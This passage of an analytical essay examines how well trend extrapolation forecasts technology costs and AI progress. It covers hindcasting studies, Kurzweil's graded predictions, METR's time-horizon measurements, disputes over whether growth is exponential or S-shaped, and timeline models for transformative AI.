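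A new technology, though, has hardly any trend to extend. The geothermal study describes a method for such cases, which Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be adapted to its site, then used these ratings to choose a range of learning rates from similar technologies. In tests on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. Experts seem to be better at describing a design than at predicting its price. Using complexity to choose learning rates also fits McNerney and colleagues' model, in which costs fall more slowly when a technology's components depend heavily on one another.

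### Which technologies enter the data

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and gas pipelines. Their study therefore tests how well forecasters can predict the costs of technologies that improve, not whether technologies in general improve.

The selection may also make the forecasts look better than they were. Farmer and Lafond applied the significance test to each technology's complete record, including the years they later forecast. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten would show little average change and would probably fail the test, even though a forecast made halfway through would have been among the least accurate. The effect is probably limited, since four-fifths of the technologies passed and some of these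 had clear breaks in their trends. But the error rate for someone choosing promising technologies in advance could be higher than the one in the study.

The original 66 were not a random sample either, because Farmer and Lafond used the records they could find. About three-quarters of the 53 they kept are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972 to illustrate falling costs. Lafond and colleagues, whose data largely overlap with these, warn of a likely "strong sample bias". A technology that failed early would seldom have left a long series of prices to collect.

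Other flaws in the data make forecasting look harder than it is. Television prices, for example, are not adjusted for improvements in the picture, and some records mix prices with production costs. Farmer and Lafond expect cleaner data to give better forecasts.

These datasets also include only technologies that kept the same function for years, so that a unit means the same thing at the start and the end. A kilogram of polyethylene meets this condition, but the triode does not, because it went from amplifying radio signals to switching in computers. This restriction matters for Arthur's account because the hindcasts contain almost no information about the arrival of new kinds of technology, although they are good evidence that costs fall fairly regularly once people have settled what a technology is for.

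### Why a ceiling is hard to see

Most of the records in these studies cover 10 to 40 years, so they could not show whether exponential trends eventually level off. A ceiling is also hard to detect early, because growth slows only slightly at first. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where x is the current level and K is the ceiling, so when x reaches a tenth of K, the rate has fallen by only a tenth.

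The table shows how the slowdown develops and how far off an exponential forecast would be if made when the technology was still far below its ceiling.

| Share of ceiling reached | Remaining share of initial growth rate | Exponential forecast divided by actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 10% | 10.00 |

Random shocks hide even a fairly large slowdown. Suppose a technology initially improves by 10% a year with a volatility of 15 percentage points, as solar modules did. Distinguishing an average of 9% from one of 10% with the usual level of confidence would take about 900 years of data, and distinguishing 5% from 10% would take about 36 years. But a logistic curve with this initial rate takes only 22 years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half, so the technology would be past the halfway point before the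 slowdown could be distinguished from random variation.

Typical forecasting errors can also hide a ceiling. Under Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula, a ten-year forecast for solar modules is typically off by a factor of about two, the same error that comes from ignoring a ceiling until the technology is halfway to it. Slowdowns are easier to detect in steadier technologies. The cost of geothermal electricity fell by about 5% a year with a volatility of only about 2 percentage points, so three or four years at half that rate would be enough to show a slowdown. If the rate of decline fell by only a tenth, however, the change would take some eighty years to detect.

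The same early data can fit S-curves with many different ceilings, including very high ones. This uncertainty does not justify assuming that growth will stay exponential, but it means that anyone forecasting an S-curve has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence. Moore did this in 1975 by asking how much further each technique for shrinking circuits could go.

### Levelling off too soon, and trends that ended

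Forecasts of solar power show that forecasters can expect growth to level off too early. In 2014 the International Energy Agency published a scenario with high use of renewable energy, in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. The agency had recently raised that figure from 11%. Farmer and Lafond compared the scenario with a simple extrapolation. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years, while total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year. Solar supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy, and if both trends continued, it would supply 20% by 2027.

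Solar's share of total energy had been growing by about 39% a year. Even the agency's optimistic scenario assumed that growth would slow sharply. In that scenario, solar reached 16% of electricity by 2050, which required its share of electricity to grow by only about 10% a year. Solar power has since grown much faster than that.

The extrapolation was wrong too, and solar will miss the 2027 target by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond offered the extrapolation only for perspective, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. A 1980 forecast of nuclear output based on past growth would have been far too high, and growth in wind power changed abruptly around 1988. Installing a technology also requires sites, finance and grid connections, which a falling module price does not provide.

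Aircraft speed is an example of a trend that ended. The American military's SR-71 Blackbird set the speed record for a crewed jet aircraft in 1976, and that record still stands. The supersonic airliner Concorde began carrying passengers the same year and has since retired without a faster successor. A forecast that extended the earlier rise in speed beyond 1976 would have been too high for the past half century.

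Aircraft speeds stopped rising before designers reached a physical limit. Concorde was too expensive to run, and satellites could do much of the Blackbird's work of photographing other countries, so people who still wanted those photographs no longer needed a faster aircraft. This outcome is hard to predict from a curve of speeds. It is easier to explain with Arthur's account, in which technologies serve needs and lose their place when something else serves those needs better.

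Sometimes a trend ends in one measure but continues in another. Processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, and the total number of calculations per second kept growing. A forecast that extended the earlier growth in clock speed would have been badly wrong, but calculations per dollar, the measure Kurzweil uses, showed no comparable break. However, only software that could divide its work among several processors could benefit from the gain.

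### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 and 2019, many of them about how people would use technology. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports how volunteers graded 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers judged 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, from the website Youtopia, judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

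Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 predictions that Ray Kurzweil had made for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with 10% undecided. His predictions for twenty years ahead did clearly worse than those for ten years ahead.

Some of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from wording. One commenter on Armstrong's results notes that Kurzweil seems to call a product common once people can buy it, while others would wait until they saw it often. The number of predictions also depends on how someone divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would remain mostly conventional. The graders counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true.

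The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best. Under the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers ignored how obvious or specific a prediction was, so an easy one counted as much as a surprising one. The assessment also didn't compare Kurzweil with other forecasters from 1999, who might well have done worse. Armstrong considers 30% much better than chance for predictions this specific, though nobody has worked out what score chance would give. The grades do show that Kurzweil's estimate of his own accuracy is far too high.

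His hardware trend held up better than most of his other predictions. He later reported that computation per dollar doubled every sixteen months from 2005 to 2023. If it had doubled at that rate from 2000, a thousand dollars in 2023 would have bought about a fiftieth of the computation he forecast in 2001. That would put the trend between seven and eight years behind. Computation per dollar kept growing exponentially, as he predicted, but the growth did not keep speeding up as he expected.

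Kurzweil was less accurate about which hardware would produce the growth. He expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a common form of computing circuit in 2019, but the industry still used silicon.

His worst failures involved virtual reality. He predicted that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images realistic enough to be mistaken for someone in the room, and that an equally realistic artificial sense of touch would be widely available. Faster chips could supply the computation these predictions required, but not the new devices or the demand for them.

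Remote work shows how a technology's use can lag behind its availability. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019. Video calls were good enough by then, but most people still met in person. Many switched within weeks in 2020 because of the pandemic, but the volunteers had instructions to ignore it.

Software is harder to classify. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that several of Kurzweil's predictions about speech recognition and automatic translation came true only in the last few years before the deadline. The commenter doubts that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating the performance of the methods then in use, which relied on statistics about short sequences of words or sounds. The later progress came from neural networks, which Kurzweil had expected to be in wide use.

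## Measurements of AI progress and the dispute over the shape of the curve

Neural networks eventually delivered several of the advances in speech recognition and translation that Kurzweil had predicted, but their progress is hard to plot on a curve like his. Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and no score can rise above 100%. Scores flatten near that limit even if the systems keep improving, so they can't show whether progress is exponential.

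METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids this limit by measuring a system's ability by how long people take to do the same tasks. On a logarithmic chart, its results have so far followed a fairly straight line, much like Kurzweil's plot of computers. Other researchers dispute how long the line will continue and what its units mean.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

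*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. A computer scores every task.

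Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length.

Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues assume that its chance of success, p, falls with the length of the task, t, along a logistic curve:

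p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the system's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. β sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. In the real data, the task length at which systems succeeded 80% of the time was one-sixth to one-quarter of the 50% horizon. METR ignores how long the AI system takes.

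The last step fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizons are estimated without the release dates, so the method does not build in the exponential pattern.

### The series and its revisions

METR (2026) replaced this first edition in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table combines estimates from several dates.

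| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 2025 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | after March 2026 |
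| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins.

| Edition | Systems fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2025 | 2024 only | 143 days | 5.9-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
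| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut amounts to five or six weeks of progress.

A shortage of long tasks is more serious. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set of tasks as "nearly saturated". To locate a system's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the system often fails, but its longest tasks take people only about 30 hours. METR warns on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and it cannot show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

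The human times are uncertain too. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A "two-hour task" therefore means two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tested how much such uncertainties matter. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing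 its slope. The slope would change if stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

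### An S-curve through the same points

Kwa and colleagues had considered an S-curve, but their fit put its inflection, the point where absolute growth is fastest, far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) instead put the inflection in the past, on 6 June 2025. The paper fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves, not their logarithms, using the 15 leading systems in METR's data up to November 2025.

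A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the inflection date, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

The S-curve fits the 15 points closely. Its mean squared error is 27, a typical miss of about 5 minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, a typical miss of about 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues measured the fit on the same points they had used to draw the curve, and the S-curve has one more adjustable parameter than the exponential. They say they had too little data to hold any back for a test.

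The choice of error measure matters more. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes when the true figure is four, and gives a recent system 150 minutes when the true figure is 160. The squared errors are 16 and 100. The 6% miss on the recent system counts six times as much as the twofold miss on GPT-4, so the newest few points largely determine the shape of the curve. METR's method uses logarithms, where a twofold miss counts the same at any length. Scoring both curves in raw minutes therefore favours the S-curve, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

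Later systems soon passed the implied ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, reached about 12 hours, roughly three times the ceiling, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. These figures come from METR's newer edition, but the change of edition altered the estimates by much less than a factor of three. Eleven days before the preprint's date, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 above the ceiling, at 320 minutes, but that system is not among the 15.

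### Two S-curves multiplied together

The second model in the paper is more interesting. It separates the ability of the base model, which comes mainly from training a large network on a great deal of text, from the ability to reason, meaning to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first major system trained specifically to do this. The time horizon h is then

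h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

where b and r are S-curves for base ability and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. For systems without reasoning, r is zero. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning builds on a strong base model and makes it more useful. Their fit puts the inflection for base models on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026.

They support the model with a theorem about the product of k S-curves whose inflections are evenly spaced. If each curve grows at a rate of 1 in its early, nearly exponential phase, the product grows at a rate of k. Each curve stops contributing soon after its inflection, which lowers the total rate by about 1. With three S-curves whose inflections come at times 4, 8 and 12, the product grows at a rate of almost 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and only 0.1 at time 14. After the last inflection, the product stays within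 a factor of four of its ceiling.

On a logarithmic chart, such a product looks straight at first and then bends gradually. The growth rate in the theorem can only fall because all the S-curves are there from the beginning, but growth sped up after 2024 in METR's data. The fitted model can produce this speedup because the factor 1 + γ₂r stays at 1 until reasoning arrives and then rises. Steady growth over a long period would need a series of such arrivals.

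This resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, except that here each new technology multiplies the effect of the old one instead of replacing it. It also fits Arthur's account of combination.

The two-part model matches METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so the result for Opus 4.6 could not distinguish between them. A doubling time of 207 days predicted a horizon of less than five hours in February 2026, so both forecasts were much too low. METR's November update is a better test because the two forecasts differed by then. If horizons on automatically scored tasks were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reports, they did not level off in mid-2026.

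Ge and colleagues wanted to show that METR's data were compatible with a plateau. They did not claim to have a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although its abstract still states the aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

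### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. "Sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve. He accepts that every exponential ends, but points out that it need not end when someone happens to be analysing it. He lists the single S-curve alongside United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off too soon.

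Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't understand the cause, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that one should expect a process to continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the present era of AI from 2019 and so expects the trend to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it lasts less than two.

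The rule assumes only that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. The trend then has an even chance of being in its first half, with more time ahead than behind. More generally, a trend that is *a* years old has an *a*/(*a* + *r*) chance of lasting at least *r* more years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years, which leaves Alexander's 22% chance that it ends sooner.

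Seven years is the median, not the average as he says. The formula's average is infinite because very long survival times are too likely. The formula gives a one-in-ten chance that the trend ends within about nine months and a one-in-ten chance that it lasts more than 63 years. This is a reasonable argument against announcing that a plateau has begun, but it gives little support for predicting when the trend will end.

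The answer also depends on what counts as the trend. If it began with reasoning systems in September 2024, it was 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the chance that it ends within two years rises to 55%. If it is Kurzweil's trend in computation per dollar, which he plots from 1939, the chance is about 2%. Lindy's law provides no way to choose between them. People also don't look at trends at random moments, since a trend attracts attention when it has been growing unusually fast.

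Moore's 1975 revision shows how much knowledge of the underlying process can improve a forecast. The number of components had doubled yearly for 16 years, so Lindy's law would have given the trend a 24% chance of ending within five years. Moore knew the techniques behind the trend and expected the slowdown. Alexander would presumably agree that such knowledge improves on Lindy's law. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are also a better reason than Lindy's law to expect trends to persist, because they are at least based on real technologies, though not on AI.

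Alexander's reply is convincing about the date, but it doesn't address the claim that exponential growth will stop if nobody finds further components as important as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that only people who know the field can judge whether such breakthroughs will come, and their curves provide no evidence on that question.

### What changed in 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, looks for the effect of reasoning in a wider set of data. It uses four measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, an index built from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It takes the logarithm of the time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

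Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and measured how well they predicted the following months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. This hindcasting avoids the main weakness of Ge and colleagues' comparison. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the others. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, perhaps because its rules allow only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems.

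These results support Ge and colleagues' idea that a new component changed the curve. They don't settle whether a plateau will follow, because none of Epoch AI's eight curves is an S-curve. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the two lines, including some with very different consequences later on. Within the same few months that reasoning arrived, developers also began to use more computing power to produce each answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on problems and is rewarded for success.

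There are signs of a second acceleration. In November 2026, METR reported on its 11-week examination of internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

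If METR is right, this is the feedback that Kurzweil put at the centre of his law. But outsiders can't easily check the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published version. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that one could argue from public systems alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same. Ruling that out requires including Anthropic's unreleased systems.

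### Tasks that a computer cannot score

Nearly all of these measurements come from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes progress easy to both measure and produce, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or its environment kept changing. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. This is only limited evidence that the trend extends to real-world work, because even the messy tasks had automatic scoring.

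METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America gives no earlier results for comparison, so these tests show a gap in AI performance between kinds of work but not how quickly it is closing.

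In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal company data to argue that AI systems at OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. He also says that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete internally at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Real work is closer to what most readers of METR's chart care about, but these data are a poor basis for a growth rate because they cover only four months and the mix of tasks is not fixed. If employees hand over harder jobs as the systems improve, the success rate at a given task length may hardly move.

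### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty should then increase as much between a 3-minute task and a 30-minute task as between a 30-minute task and a 5-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks.

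The analysis used methods from educational testing, where statisticians jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability. In its main model, the chance of success depends on the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. Difficulty can follow any curve that never falls as the time humans need for a task increases, and tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty.

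The estimated curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is barely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one, so a system that improves slightly can move through this range very quickly. The step from 30 minutes to 5 hours needs a much larger improvement. Nguyen and Fithian tested their estimates on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and their predictions were better than those of a standard straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain in prediction came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4.

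Their data also suggest that, at its 50% horizon, a system completes some tasks almost every time and fails others almost every time, so repeating an attempt would often not help. If a system's repeated attempts at a task were independent, they would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential pattern. They found that, on a common scale, METR's published horizons match their estimates of ability almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. The straight-line assumption spreads the effect of the flat region across the whole range, so METR's chart may track ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the present tasks. The curve could flatten again at a week or a month, so that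 horizons would jump with little gain in ability, or it could steepen, so that horizons would barely grow even as ability improved.

### Whether the scale has meaningful intervals

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that no existing scale can show how fast AI capability is growing. Saying that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which equal steps always represent equal improvements, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis thinks that measures of AI can rank systems fairly well but cannot provide a scale of this kind.

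The Epoch Capabilities Index is his main example. It assumes that a system's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from the results of many systems on many benchmarks. The choice of a logistic curve fixes the intervals. It makes a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark equal to a rise from 95% to 98%, and another S-shaped curve might fit the scores as well but space the systems differently. The units are also a convention. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores 150 now.

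Progress looks roughly linear on this index. GPT-4 scores about 126, which is 24 points below GPT-5. METR's time horizon grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes between the two systems, a factor of 61, or almost six doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about four points on the index. The index behaves much like the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two charts largely agree on the facts even though one shows a line and the other an exponential.

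Lewis suggests that the trend may be exponential because human working time rises steeply with difficulty. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but few people would call the maintainers that much more capable. He adds that treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability has odd consequences. METR's corrected figures give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, a horizon of 719 minutes. If the horizon measured capability directly, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI before it.

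He also questions the acceleration of 2024. METR's task set combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones that take many steps. A small gain in reliability at each step compounds into a large gain over a long task, so steady underlying progress could look like acceleration as systems reach the longer tasks. The Epoch index gained many tests of multi-step reasoning at about the time reasoning systems appeared. If both measures changed in this way, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Epoch AI's comparison of curves does not rule this out, because it uses the same measures.

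The argument is strong against the claim that AI capability in general grows exponentially. It is weaker against the claim that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every few months, because hours are real units whether or not they measure intelligence. If someone forecasts that AI systems will complete most month-long software tasks by a certain year, people can also check that forecast without deciding how much more intelligent the systems have become.

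Lewis's point removes most of the significance of 6 June 2025, because a logistic curve has an inflection point when plotted in minutes but not on the logarithmic scale METR uses. A true plateau, by contrast, would appear on any scale.

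## Forecasts of transformative AI built on each account

Forecasters call AI transformative if it would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To date it from a trend, they choose a level of some measured quantity that they think would be enough, count the doublings from the present level to that one, and multiply by the doubling time. They estimate the doubling time from past data, but the level is a matter of judgement. Among writers who see technology more as Arthur does, few give dates. They tend to doubt that any single level would be enough, because people have to combine a new capability with other technologies and fit it into organisations before it changes much.

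### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil uses the human brain as his benchmark for computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would reproduce what a brain does, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He forecast the software separately. He expected brain scans to let researchers build working models of the brain's regions during the 2020s, and a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from people by questioning them in writing, by 2029. The 2029 date therefore depends on a forecast about neuroscience as well as on the exponential trend in computing.

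Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity starts from the same figure. Ten billion brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, and he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much in the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would add 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judged this change profound enough to count as the Singularity. The curve itself does not change at that point, so the date depends on the threshold he chose. At the sixteen-month doubling time he now reports, a threshold of a million times human capacity would make the date about 13 years earlier, and a hundredfold error in his estimate for one brain would move the hardware date by about nine years.

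Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Training neural networks on text produced AI systems that can hold convincing conversations, with little help from brain scans. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025) reports that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The rules of Kurzweil's 2029 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor require longer, two-hour interviews.

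### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the computation needed to train an AI system, whereas Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run one. Cotra based several estimates, or "anchors", on biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need roughly that many. Repeating all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. Her other anchors estimate the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to a brain, and most fall between 10³² and 10³⁶ operations.

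Cotra weighted each anchor and estimated when somebody could afford the training, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets. Her median estimate for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

A simplified calculation shows how the forecast date depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that the largest affordable training run in 2025 has 10²⁶ operations and that transformative AI needs 10³⁴, a gap of 26.6 doublings. If chip prices and the computation needed for a given performance both halve every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years, the gap shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year and closes in about 20 years. Cotra assumed a similar rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI later estimated that the computation language models needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, with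 the other assumptions unchanged, the gap closes in about 11 years.

Even so, the choice of anchor matters more than the trends. The smallest and largest anchors are 56 doublings apart, which is 43 years at the slower rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the requirements of one can't be used to estimate those of the other. The objection is strong, and forecasters since Cotra have mostly replaced biological anchors with direct measurements of what AI systems can do.

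### From a time horizon to a date

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, is the simplest of these measurements to extrapolate. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working month after about 14 months, in mid-2027. If it doubled every seven months, close to METR's long-run rate, it would take 24 months, until spring 2028.

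The starting point is only a lower bound, and the calculation describes a system that fails half the time. By METR's data, an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would take another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or eight to ten months at the faster rate. The calculation also leaves out work that a computer cannot score. It assumes a constant doubling time, but AI could speed up its own development, or shortages of money and chips could slow it.

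Cotra, who now works at METR, has raised a further difficulty on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A team can split a month-long software project into parts, but it can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an AI system that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might make continuous progress on projects of any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without much change in ability. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take a person two months.

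Cotra's own forecast shows how quickly such extrapolations can go out of date. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra then raised her year-end forecast to over 100 hours, with the caveat that it might no longer be possible to measure the horizon.

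### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has built one of the most detailed trend models. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 forecast of the next five years as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the period.

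The group defines its milestones by what a company would rather give up. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a superhuman AI researcher once it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

At first the model assumed that an automated coder would arrive at a particular time horizon. One of its 33 parameters controlled whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model in the title has eight parameters.

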